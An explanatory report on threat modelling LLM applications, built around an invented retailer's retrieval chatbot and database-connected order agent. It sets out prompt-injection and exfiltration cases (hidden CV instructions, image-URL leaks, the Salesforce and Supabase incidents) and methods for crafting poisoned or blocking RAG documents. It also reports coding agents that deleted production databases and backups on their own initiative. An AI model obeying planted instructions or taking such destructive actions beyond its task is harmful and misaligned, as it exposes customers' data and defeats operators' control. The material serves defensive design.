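# Threat modelling LLM applications: retrieval-augmented chatbots and agents with database access

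## What threat modelling asks, and how a chatbot differs from an agent

Threat modelling is the practice of working out what could go wrong with a system, and which protections to build first, before an attack or failure. Engineers developed it for ordinary software such as websites and payment systems, but it also applies to programs built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a given text continues. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, in *What is threat modeling?*, defines the practice as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. A representation can be a diagram or a written description, so the work can begin before any code exists.

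A threat, in this usage, is an action that can cause harm. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* offers the example of a program interface to which anyone can connect and run commands without proving who they are. Most modern threat modelling follows four questions from the consultant Adam Shostack, and Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives their exact wording:

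1. *What are we working on?* The answer describes the system: its parts, the data that flows between them and the people who use it. Teams often draw it as a data-flow diagram.
2. *What can go wrong?* The answer is a set of threats to that particular system.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* For each threat the team builds a protection, drops the feature that creates the threat, or accepts the risk knowingly.
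4. *Did we do a good job?* The team checks that the protections work and that the description still matches the system.

The fourth question in the Threat Modeling Manifesto is whether the job was "good enough". The word "enough" implies that some threats will remain when the work stops, which is realistic for anything built on an LLM.

The examples from here on use an invented online retailer that has 2,000,000 customers and runs two LLM systems. The help chatbot answers customers and staff from 20,000 help pages, staff procedures and supplier manuals. Its only tool is retrieval, and it shows formatted text in a web page. The order agent works on the retailer's live customer, order and payment tables, where it can change addresses, cancel orders and issue refunds.

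Many teams answer the second question with STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six types of threat. *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems*, from Sophos, applies the checklist to AI. Each type has a simple example at the retailer.

| Type of threat | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A stranger gives a customer's name and order number, and the order agent treats the stranger as that customer |
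| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone at a supplier alters the safety instructions in a manual that the help chatbot retrieves |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can prove it | A customer denies having cancelled an order, and the log shows the cancellation but not who asked for it |
| Information disclosure | Showing data to people who may not see it | The help chatbot quotes the staff procedure for fraud checks to a customer |
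| Denial of service | Making a system unusable for others | Someone sends thousands of very long questions and uses up the month's budget for the LLM |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one does not have | A customer gets the order agent to issue a refund that only a supervisor may approve |

STRIDE carries over to LLMs fairly well. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* uses it with a data-flow diagram to look for conventional threats, such as eavesdropping, alongside adversarial and conversational ones. But none of STRIDE's six categories comfortably covers errors that occur without an attack, such as the help chatbot giving a customer the wrong returns deadline. A team that works only from STRIDE has to add these errors separately.

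### How a retrieval chatbot and an agent work

Before each call to an LLM, the application combines text from several sources into one input. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, a vendor's guide, lists these sources: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message, retrieved documents, tool outputs and the earlier conversation. The model processes all of this as a single stream of tokens (words or fragments of words), and nothing in the stream enforces a boundary between the operator's words and a stranger's.

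The help chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means finding passages relevant to a question in a document store and giving them to the LLM to answer from. Indexing happens before customers ask any questions. A program splits each document into passages, perhaps a few paragraphs long. A second neural network, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers or more) so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. The program stores each vector next to its passage. If the retailer's 20,000 documents yield five passages each, the index holds 100,000 vectors.

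When a question comes in, the application turns it into a vector **q** with the same embedding model and compares it with the vector **p** of each stored passage. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (|**q**| |**p**|)

A value near 1 means that the two vectors point in almost the same direction. The application adds the text of the few highest-scoring passages to the LLM's input, beside the question and the system prompt, and the LLM writes an answer. The LLM never searches the 20,000 documents itself; it gets perhaps five passages that other software picked. The formula measures only closeness of subject, so a false passage about returns can score as high as a true one, and a passage meant for staff can score as high as one meant for customers.

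The order agent works with a relational database, which keeps data in tables of rows and columns. SQL is the standard language for reading and changing that data. The statement `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = 48211` fetches the status of one order. `UPDATE` changes rows and `DELETE` removes them, and a statement without a `WHERE` clause applies to every row in the table.

An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM chooses actions, such as database queries, and receives their results before choosing the next. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never came and asks for a refund. The application sends the LLM the system prompt, a description of the available tools and the customer's message. The LLM outputs a tool call, which is a request for ordinary software to carry out, in this case a `SELECT` on the orders table. The software runs the query, appends the resulting rows to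 the input and calls the LLM again. The next output may be a request to issue a refund. The loop ends when the LLM outputs a reply to the customer.

The LLM produces text but has no connection to the database. The software that acts on that text holds the permissions, so the retailer can refuse a request there. Whatever a query returns, including a delivery note that a customer typed last week, becomes part of the LLM's input and can influence its next action.

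### Prompt injection and the confusable deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM depart from its operator's instructions. It is direct if the user types it, as when a customer tells a help chatbot to ignore its rules and recite its system prompt. It is indirect if it arrives in a document, a record or a tool result, and its author may never use the system. The usual example is a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs. One candidate adds a line to the CV that human readers cannot see, instructing the model to approve the application. The model follows the instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV only as material to assess.

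The name recalls SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old. In its simplest form, a website builds a query by joining its own SQL to whatever a visitor typed into a search box. A visitor who types SQL instead of a search term can then change what the query does, and may read or alter the whole database behind the page. Programmers have a remedy in the parameterised query. The program sends the database a statement with a placeholder, such as `WHERE order_id = ?`, and sends the visitor's text separately as the value. The database never interprets that value as an instruction, whatever it contains. (Placeholders stand for values only. Where a visitor can choose a table or a column, the program has to check the name against a fixed list.)

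In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argued that comparing the two is dangerous and that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. He reasoned that parameterised queries work against SQL injection because they enforce a distinction the database engine already makes between instructions, which it executes, and data, which it stores or compares. An LLM makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which part of the input is data, imposes a distinction on a mechanism that lacks it.

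In the order agent, the LLM writes the SQL statement, so a successful injection produces a well-formed query that the database will not reject as malformed.

David C instead compares an LLM to a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its privileges. The order agent fits this description because it can refund anyone's order, while the customer writing to it has a claim only on their own. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A designer should therefore assume it will be confused, and plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the retailer cannot accept the risk that remains after its precautions, an LLM may be unsuitable for the job.

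David C bases this argument on how the models work. He writes that a cure may never come, but he does not prove that one is impossible. He agrees that training and detection reduce the risk, and cites Microsoft's finding that marking the data sections of an input makes injection harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction, and he warns against any product whose seller claims to stop injection altogether.

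How well current models resist prompt injection is best measured directly, by attacking them, because a low incident count can have several causes. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks, compared its 2026 ranking for LLM applications with a record of real incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but by incidents alone it would have missed the top ten, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had hardly tried yet or if victims had not noticed.

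Even a good defence can fail against repeated attempts. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts, and attempts succeed or fail independently, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. These figures are invented, and independence is a simplification. An attacker who learns from failures does better, and one whose failures set off an alarm does worse. David C advises logging failed tool calls for the latter reason, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. A parameterised query, unlike the filter, still holds after a hundred attempts. The two sides disagree less about whether defences help than about how much a designer can rely on them, which depends on how much damage a single successful attack would do.

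### Saying something wrong and doing something wrong

At the retailer, the harm from a compromise differs sharply between the two systems. A compromised help chatbot mainly gives out false or internal information, such as a wrong returns policy or a staff procedure. A person usually still has to act on the answer before money or goods move. A compromised order agent also acts on its own, issuing a refund or sending a parcel to another address before anyone has read its output. Rick Caccia, chief executive of the security company WitnessAI, described the change as one "from what a model can say to what a system can do" in an announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). His company sells protection for such systems and sponsors the project, but the distinction doesn't depend on his endorsement.

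An agent can also do damage without an attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), slides by a leader of OWASP's work on agents, cites a Replit coding agent that carried out a maintenance task it had devised itself and deleted a production database.

The labels "chatbot" and "agent" don't determine how much harm a system can do, though. A chatbot that gives the wrong voltage from a supplier's manual can injure someone, while an agent that can only look up the delivery date of the customer's own parcel can do little harm. A product can also gain new powers without changing its name, as when a chatbot gets a button for cancelling orders. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, another vendor's guide, suggests sorting systems by capability instead, according to whether they can call tools, whether they carry anything over from one session to the next, and what they can write to, including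 anything downstream that depends on that data.

### What the OWASP lists offer

OWASP's GenAI Security Project maintains two lists of security risks that a team is likely to come across early on. The list for LLM applications was updated in August 2026, replacing the 2025 edition. The list for agentic applications, which covers agents as defined above, was published in December 2025 with 2026 in its title. This report takes the ten entries of the first list from SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and those of the second from Sotiropoulos.

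| Rank | LLM applications, 2026 | Agentic applications, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
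| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency means giving an LLM more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. Hidden context is whatever the application puts into the input without showing it to the user, such as the system prompt and tool descriptions. Vector and embedding weaknesses are faults in the retrieval system. Invicti (2026) explains in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* that the first list covers a model that serves as a component inside an application, while the second covers a model that acts, with tools, memory and downstream consequences. OWASP considers each list incomplete without the other, and the order agent needs both.

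The lists are useful. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the newer LLM list explains the risks, gives attack scenarios and mitigations, and links each risk to established security frameworks. It is also based on better evidence than earlier versions. Invicti reports that the compilers gathered 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. These incidents determined a quarter of the ranking, and a vote of practitioners determined the rest. The vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, the ordinary error that STRIDE has no category for. Voters ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data. Because the incidents had only a quarter of the weight, it rose just two places, from ninth to seventh.

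A ranking of this sort averages over thousands of systems, so its order may not suit the retailer's two. Improper output handling is last on the LLM list, but it includes web pages that automatically fetch outside resources named in a model's output, which can leak data. Because the help chatbot shows formatted text in a web page, this risk may deserve attention in the first week. Insecure communication between agents doesn't apply to the retailer, which has only one agent. A stolen staff password would expose the same records as a prompt injection. It is a conventional threat, so a team working only from lists of LLM risks could easily miss it.

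In *LLM in the Middle*, a systematic review of 198 works on attacks and defences, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) observe that with so many known threats, it is hard to pick out those that apply to a specific design. They therefore analyse threats separately for different use cases, including chatbots, RAG systems and agents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project calls its agentic list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (2025), a "clear starting point", and publishes a separate reference on agentic threats based on threat models.

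Of Shostack's questions, the lists help answer what can go wrong and supply some ideas about what to do. They don't cover what the retailer is working on. The team has to establish for itself which suppliers can edit a manual after the retailer has approved it, and whether the order agent's database account can reach every customer's records in the payment table or only those of the customer who is writing.

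## Mapping each system: data, permissions and who can write to it

Teams usually answer Shostack's first question with a data-flow diagram, which shows people, outside organisations, programs, data stores and the flows between them. They then mark each trust boundary, where data or requests pass between parts of the system that the team trusts to different degrees. For an LLM application, they should also note beside each flow which account the call runs under and who could have written the text.

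### The two diagrams

Both of the retailer's systems use an LLM that an outside company hosts. In the diagrams below each line is one flow, and `||` marks a trust boundary. This is the help chatbot:

```
supplier       -- manual -->                       || document store
staff editor   -- help page or procedure -->          document store
document store -- text -->                            indexing program
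indexing prog. -- vectors and passages -->            vector index

customer/staff -- question -->                     || web application
vector index   -- 5 passages -->                   || web application
web app        -- prompt, passages, question -->   || LLM provider
LLM provider   -- answer -->                       || web application
web app        -- formatted answer -->             || reader's browser
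browser        -- request for image in answer -->  || outside server
web app        -- whole conversation -->              log
```

And this is the order agent:

```
customer       -- message -->                      || application
application    -- prompt, message, results -->     || LLM provider
LLM provider   -- SQL or refund request -->        || application
application    -- SQL -->                          || live database
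live database  -- rows, comments, errors -->       || application
application    -- refund -->                       || payment company
application    -- reply -->                        || customer
application    -- messages, SQL, rows -->             log
```

An answer from the help chatbot can contain an image, which the reader's browser fetches from whatever address the answer gives. That address can include a few words of the conversation, so the chatbot can send data to the server's owner even without a tool for sending data. The image request is easy to leave out of the chatbot's diagram because nobody at the retailer wrote a function for it.

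The LLM's output crosses a trust boundary when it returns to the retailer's system, even though the retailer chose and pays the provider. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), treats the LLM as an untrusted code generator whose output other software must check before executing it.

Next come the accounts. Suppose the first versions of both systems run as follows.

| Call | Account | What the account can do |
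|---|---|---|
| The help chatbot searches the index | `help_search` | Read all 100,000 passages |
| The indexing program updates the index | `help_index` | Read every document and replace any passage |
| A browser fetches an image named in an answer | The reader's own browser | Contact any outside server |
| The order agent runs SQL | `order_agent` | Read, change and delete any row in the customer, order and payment tables |
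| The order agent requests a refund | The retailer's key at the payment company | Refund any past payment |
| Either system calls the LLM | The retailer's key at the LLM provider | Spend the LLM budget |

`help_search` and `order_agent` use the same permissions no matter who is asking. `help_search` searches the same passages for a customer as for a fraud investigator, and `order_agent` connects each customer to the database through an account that can access every customer's orders.

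The diagram should also name the assets, meaning anything the retailer would mind losing. Dehghantanha groups an agent's assets into sensitive data, credentials, the underlying machines and the integrity of the agent's behaviour. The help chatbot's assets include the staff procedures and the accuracy of safety instructions, while the order agent's include money, goods and the records of 2,000,000 customers. Both systems also hold keys, which an injection could reveal if they ever enter the LLM's input. If the application keeps the database password out of that input, an injection can't reveal it but can still misuse the database connection.

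### Who can write the text that reaches the model

For every data flow into the LLM, the team asks who can write the text. That person is often not the owner of the data store that holds it.

| Text | Reaches | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and messages | Both | Customers, and anyone using a customer's login |
| Help pages and staff procedures | Help chatbot | Staff editors |
| Product manuals | Help chatbot | Suppliers, and anyone who takes over a supplier's account |
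| Names, addresses and order notes | Order agent | Customers, people sending gifts, staff |
| Product reviews | Order agent, if its account can read that table | Anyone who opens a customer account |
| Column comments | Order agent | Developers, contractors and database tools |
| Error messages | Order agent | The database, sometimes repeating a customer's text |
| Stored conversations | Both | Earlier users, and the LLM itself |

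Column comments are short descriptions that developers attach to database columns, for instance to explain that status 4 means "returned". An application may copy them into the LLM's input so that the model writes correct SQL. Few people think of them as documents or review changes to them.

Strangers can add records to a company's internal systems. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers a public web form that turns enquiries into sales records. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison recounts how researchers at Noma Security put instructions into such a form. When an employee later asked Salesforce's agent about the record, the agent gathered the email addresses of other leads and placed them in the address of an image. Salesforce restricted the sites from which its pages could load images, but one permitted domain had expired and the researchers had registered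 it.

Error reports have the same weakness. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a security company's collection of cases, includes Tenet Security's tests on Sentry, a service that collects errors from running software. A website's key for submitting error reports is public, so anyone can submit a false report. Tenet found 2,388 organisations open to this. In its controlled tests, more than 100 coding agents acted on false reports, some by running code the reports recommended.

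Text saved from one conversation can affect later ones. Intrinsec also describes how Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts tried to make people's assistants remember the companies as trusted sources. If the order agent loads a summary of past conversations, a sentence written in March can influence a refund in June. The map should show the summary as a separate data store and list who can write to it.

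A team can check the list for gaps against Dehghantanha's five kinds of adversary: an outsider who talks to the system, someone who provides content it reads, someone who attacks its software suppliers, an insider, and an attacker who controls a service it depends on. At the retailer, the content provider could be a supplier's employee or a customer who wrote an order note.

### A catalogue of risks for retrieval systems

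The team can also compare its diagram of the help chatbot with the model in *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026), which divides RAG into 11 modules. Seven form a sequence: acquiring documents, preparing them, indexing them, preparing the query, retrieving passages, processing those passages and generating the answer. The other four are optional and handle knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts), media other than text, conversation memory and the orchestration of actions. Eight modules have an attack surface, meaning an attacker can act on them directly. An attacker can reach the other three (document preparation, vector indexing and the processing of retrieved passages) only through another module.

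The threat model has two main trust boundaries. The first is where outside documents enter the system, since an attacker may have written them and they stay in storage. The second is where retrieved passages join the LLM's prompt, which makes indirect injection possible. A supplier's manual crosses the first boundary once, when the retailer indexes it, and the second every time a question retrieves it. Checks can therefore be slow and involve a person at the first boundary, but at the second they have to run while a customer waits. Checking at the second boundary also covers manuals indexed before the retailer started checking.

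Nouyep and colleagues attach a catalogue of 38 attacks, 12 weaknesses, 41 risks and 72 mitigations to this structure. Each attack starts from a surface, exploits a weakness and creates at least one risk to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Document poisoning, for example, starts where documents enter, exploits poor checks on where data came from, and threatens the integrity of the document collection. The catalogue links that risk to 11 mitigations. Sixteen of the 38 attacks begin at document entry, more than at any other surface.

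Six properties of a deployment then filter the 41 risks. The last column applies the published rules to the help chatbot.

| Property | Effect in the catalogue | Help chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Type of RAG | Text without a graph or other media removes 5 risks | 5 removed |
| Source of documents | Internal sources alone reduce 4 poisoning risks | Suppliers contribute, so none reduced |
| Network exposure | Isolation removes 2 risks | Public, so none removed |
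| Conversation memory | Having none removes 1 risk | It keeps conversations, so none removed |
| Location of the LLM | A cloud or hybrid LLM worsens 3 confidentiality risks | 3 worsened |
| Ability to act | Adds the orchestration surface | Nothing added |

That leaves 36 risks. In Nouyep and colleagues' worked example, a shopping search engine that handles both images and text keeps 40 of the 41. They argue that the filter is more useful for telling risks apart than for removing them, but it also does little to tell them apart here, since 33 of the help chatbot's 36 risks keep the default label. The result works as a checklist for the diagram, but not as a guide to which risks to address first.

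The catalogue draws on 43 publications, of which 31 describe attacks and only 9 describe defences. One person extracted the entries, and nobody checked whether a second person would have extracted the same ones. The catalogue treats each attack separately, so it has no entry for an injection that leads to data theft. Its compilers have not yet tried it on a production system or with working engineers. Four of the help chatbot's 36 risks, including contradictory passages and covert advertising, have no documented mitigation, and the catalogue doesn't cover runaway use of the LLM. It is even less useful for the order agent, whose ability to act adds the orchestration surface. No attack in the catalogue uses that surface, so an agent's map has to come mostly from its accounts and permissions.

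### The blast radius of each system

The blast radius is everything a compromised or mistaken model could read, change, delete or send with its permissions. To find it, the team assumes an attacker fully controls the model, then checks what each account the model uses is allowed to do.

| An obedient model could | Help chatbot | Order agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Any document in the index, a few passages per question; the system prompt; the current conversation | Any customer, order or payment record |
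| Change | No documents; only what its own answers say | Any address, order or payment record |
| Delete | Nothing | Any row in the three tables; any open order, by cancelling it |
| Send | False answers and staff procedures to the reader; parts of the conversation to an outside server, through an image or link | Records in its replies or in order notes that customers can see; refunds; parcels to a new address |

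The help chatbot's model can't run its own searches, but an attacker can reach any document by asking questions. At five passages per question, copying the whole index would take at least 20,000 questions, which someone should notice, but finding the procedure for fraud checks may take only one question.

The order agent also can't read all 2,000,000 customer records at once, because they don't fit into an LLM's input. This limit doesn't apply to changes, so one short `UPDATE` can overwrite every customer's address.

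The table leaves out any rule that exists only in the system prompt. For example, the prompt may tell the order agent to ask a supervisor about large refunds, but the model will skip that step if it obeys an attacker who tells it to. The table includes the limit if the payment company's software blocks large refunds without a supervisor's approval.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines three quantities that a table like this may not distinguish. The "reachable surface" is the data, systems, actions and destinations the agent can reach. The "effective blast radius" is the harm still possible with the controls in force. The "maximum completed effect" is the worst outcome possible before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. A limit on each refund isn't enough to contain the maximum completed effect, because an agent could issue 1,000 refunds just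 under the limit unless a second rule caps the total.

Some models now resist injection so well that assuming complete obedience may seem too pessimistic. In August 2026 Willison reported a test that Anthropic had commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in Claude Code, a coding agent, while it ran in a mode that replaces most human approvals with automatic checks. Anthropic had not seen the test's 72 scenarios beforehand. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any version of the mode could stop one kind of malicious software package he described.

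Even if the result holds up, it covers how often attacks succeed, not the damage a successful one could do (the blast radius). A model that makes a mistake could do the same damage as a hijacked one, because it has the same permissions. The table leaves the team to weigh both likelihood and severity when choosing controls.

### Two quick tests and what they miss

A full map takes time, but two short tests can show which systems need one first. The first, based on *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), is whether a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. With all three, an attacker can use the content to make the LLM fetch the data and send it out. Willison counts any web request as external communication, including one that loads an image, as well as a link that the user might click.

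Both of the retailer's systems have all three, as expected for the order agent. The help chatbot has them because its index mixes staff procedures with suppliers' manuals and because browsers load the images in its answers.

The second test is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

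- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check, rather than run autonomously. Meta borrowed the name from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser programmers to avoid combining untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

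The order agent fails Meta's test and can't easily drop any of the three properties, because customers have to write to it, it needs their records, and its purpose is to change orders. A person therefore has to approve its changes. Meta's example of a travel assistant asks the user to confirm each booking, which is sensible when the user would lose money from a bad one. At the retailer, the customer may be the attacker, so a member of staff has to approve. People also approve too readily. In an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers that Willison cites, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that the researchers had inserted into the session.

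Willison's test covers only the theft of data, so it misses an injection that cancels every open order. He acknowledged this gap, and in *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) he welcomed Meta's rule because it includes changes of state. But in a discussion thread on that post, writing as simonw (2025), he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, although untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. For example, if the retailer built an agent that reads product reviews and hides abusive ones, it would need no private data, yet one hostile review might cause it to hide every complaint about a faulty kettle.

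Both tests start from an attacker's text, so they miss damage done by mistake. Meta says its rule does not protect against an agent's mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges, or against misinformation in its answers. One of its approved examples is an internal coding agent that reads only trusted sources and can change production systems. Intrinsec describes an April 2026 incident, with no attacker involved, in which a coding agent working in a test environment found an access token in an unrelated file, hit a credential mismatch, and deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds as a "fix". A blast-radius table would have listed that deletion, provided the team knew about the token.

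The tests also fit a personal assistant better than a public chatbot. When the user owns the data, a reply to them is harmless and the danger lies in other channels. The help chatbot answers strangers, so an ordinary reply can leak a staff procedure. Blocking images would protect a customer's conversation from a hostile manual, but it wouldn't stop a customer from getting the procedure by asking for it.

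### Borderline systems

Suppose the retailer gives the help chatbot a read-only function that takes an order number and returns the order's status, delivery date and delivery address. The source of the order number matters most. If the LLM supplies it and the function runs under an account that can read all orders, a customer can try other people's order numbers and collect their addresses. To prevent this, the function's code can take the customer's identity from the login and refuse any order that belongs to someone else.

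Even if each capability is tolerable alone, the combination needs checking. A hostile instruction in a supplier's manual could tell the LLM to look up the customer's order and put the address into an image request. The manual, the lookup and the image together complete Willison's trifecta. OpenAI advises testing capabilities in combination as well as individually for this reason. The retailer could prevent this attack by blocking outside images and links, or by leaving the address out of the function's result. It should also leave out the order note, which would add another source of untrusted text.

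A read-only agent is less safe than it sounds. If staff use a version of the order agent that can run only `SELECT` statements, it can't issue refunds or delete anything, but it can still read every customer's record, and a disclosure can't be undone. A badly written query can also slow the live database for everyone. Customers' order notes still reach the agent's LLM, so it has property A as well as B, and it satisfies Meta's rule only if it can't send data out. Showing its answers to staff as plain text, without images or links, removes the obvious way to do that.

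Staff may also expose data by approving an agent's drafts. OpenAI discusses an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. Approval limits what the agent sends, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and can still use any other paths it is permitted. A clerk who approves 200 drafts a day may well miss a sentence about the wrong customer.

The team should also find out what makes the agent read-only. An instruction in the prompt gives no protection if the model obeys an attacker's instructions instead. A tool with no write function is better, though OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connection. A database account without write permission would still block writes after such an update.

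### Common faults in the map

A very common shortcut is to draw an arrow from the customer to the orders table. This suggests that the customer's own permissions apply there, but the queries run under the `order_agent` account. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, gives an example of what this shortcut can hide. Supabase hosts databases, and many of its users rely on row-level security, which limits the rows each user or session can see or change. The security firm General Analysis imagined a developer asking a coding assistant to list recent support tickets. In that scenario, the assistant connected under an account that bypasses row-level security and read messages that customers had written. A map that shows only people leaves out this over-privileged connection, which is itself an attack route.

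OpenAI therefore wants each request to include who is acting, on whose behalf and for what purpose, and it warns against long-lived or shared credentials. Cisco's *AI security reference architectures*, a vendor's guide, recommends limiting databases per application and per user. On the retailer's map, each arrow into the database should name the database account. The customer's identity should appear beside it only if the database or the application enforces it.

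The Supabase case also shows the mistake of treating a database as trusted because it is internal. The support tickets were in the company's own tables, but outsiders had written them. The database also gave the attacker a way to get data out. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) explains that the planted instructions directed the private data back into a text field the attacker could see. A map that marks the database as safe doesn't show how an attacker could get instructions in and data out. At the retailer, order notes could serve both purposes, because customers can write and read them.

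Teams also forget data stores that they don't consider part of the product. Cisco lists response caching, which keeps old answers for reuse, among the supplementary parts of a RAG application. If the help chatbot caches an answer it gave to a fraud investigator, it may later give the same answer to a customer who asks a similar question. Access rules on the index would not prevent this, because the chatbot would reuse the answer without searching the index.

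Logs are the largest of these stores. The order agent's log records customers' messages, the SQL and the rows returned, so after a few months it may hold much of the payment table, where developers and outside support staff can read it. Intrinsec treats leakage through logs and transcripts as a separate threat and lists two real incidents. The retailer still needs logs to know who asked for a refund. OpenAI recommends recording the person or system that started the task, the agent, the action and its destination, any approvals and the result, while removing or reducing sensitive content. For a refund, the log can include the customer's number, the order number and the amount, and omit the card details and the rest of the row.

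## False and hostile documents in a retrieval chatbot

Suppose a supplier's manual gives 1 metre as the minimum distance between an electric heater and curtains. Someone takes over the supplier's account and uploads a new version with the distance changed to 10 centimetres. A customer then asks the chatbot how close to the curtains the heater can go.

The false distance reaches the customer only if the retriever picks the altered passage for this question and the LLM then relies on it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Its experiments on questions about Wikipedia articles show why an attacker needs both. When the planted texts only repeated the question, the retriever picked them every time, but the LLM gave the attacker's answer to just 3% of the questions. Texts containing only the false claim filled about half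 of the retrieved places, and the LLM gave the attacker's answer to 69% of the questions.

### False facts, instructions and refusals

The altered distance is a false fact that looks like any other line in a manual, and the LLM is working normally when it repeats it. In indirect prompt injection, the document instead contains an instruction, such as a hidden instruction to recommend one supplier's heaters to anyone who asks about heating. Other injected instructions are meant to send private data out. Filters that look for instructions can't catch the altered distance, because it contains none. Zou and colleagues cite studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms, though David C's doubts about such filters still apply.

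A document can also make the chatbot refuse to answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed on several LLMs that a single "blocker" document in the store can do this for a particular question. An attacker might use one to stop customers finding out whether the maker has recalled a heater. One method tested refines the blocker's text by repeatedly querying the target system, without access to its internals. This worked, but the resulting documents were easy to detect. It was still an open question whether anyone could write a blocker that contains no explicit instruction and looks ordinary to a human reader. The retailer may be slow to notice a blocker, since chatbots refuse questions for many innocent reasons and customers seldom complain about refusals.

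### PoisonedRAG

Document poisoning means planting documents to change a system's answers. PoisonedRAG is the attack that most later work uses as a baseline. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, then writes texts that each have two parts. The first part is the question, which makes the text similar to what the user will ask. The second is an LLM-written passage of about 30 words that supports the wrong answer. To test the passage, the attacker gives an LLM only that passage and asks the question. If the LLM doesn't give the wrong answer, the attacker generates another passage. On average, this took about two attempts.

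Zou and colleagues planted five such texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 texts and tested 100 questions. With Google's PaLM 2 as the LLM, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of them. In two larger stores, of 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, the rates were 99% and 91%. The attacker could not read the store or query either the retriever or the LLM, but knew the exact wording of each question.

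The result is less surprising than the size of the store suggests, because the system passed only five passages to the LLM and about 96% of those were planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber the correct ones among the passages retrieved. An outsider would therefore have to get several documents on the same question into the store. This is less of an obstacle at the retailer, because one long manual can repeat a false sentence on five pages, and the indexing program will turn those pages into five passages.

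### Poisoning under more realistic conditions

Later attacks need only one document. In *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the planted document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the dataset and the model. The attacker knew the question but nothing about the retriever or the LLM under attack. However, the four LLMs were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and the stores held only 115 to 9,139 genuine passages. The lowest success rates, 61% to 63%, came from the largest store, though that store was also tested with different questions.

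Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, limited the attacker to one document of at most 100 words, which named the correct answer and argued that it was wrong. The attacker had to know the question and its correct answer. They compared this design with four earlier ones on eight LLMs from four companies. No attack was the strongest everywhere, and none of the five defences tested stopped poisoning in every setting. A defence that a vendor has tested against one attack on one model may therefore do much worse on the retailer's system.

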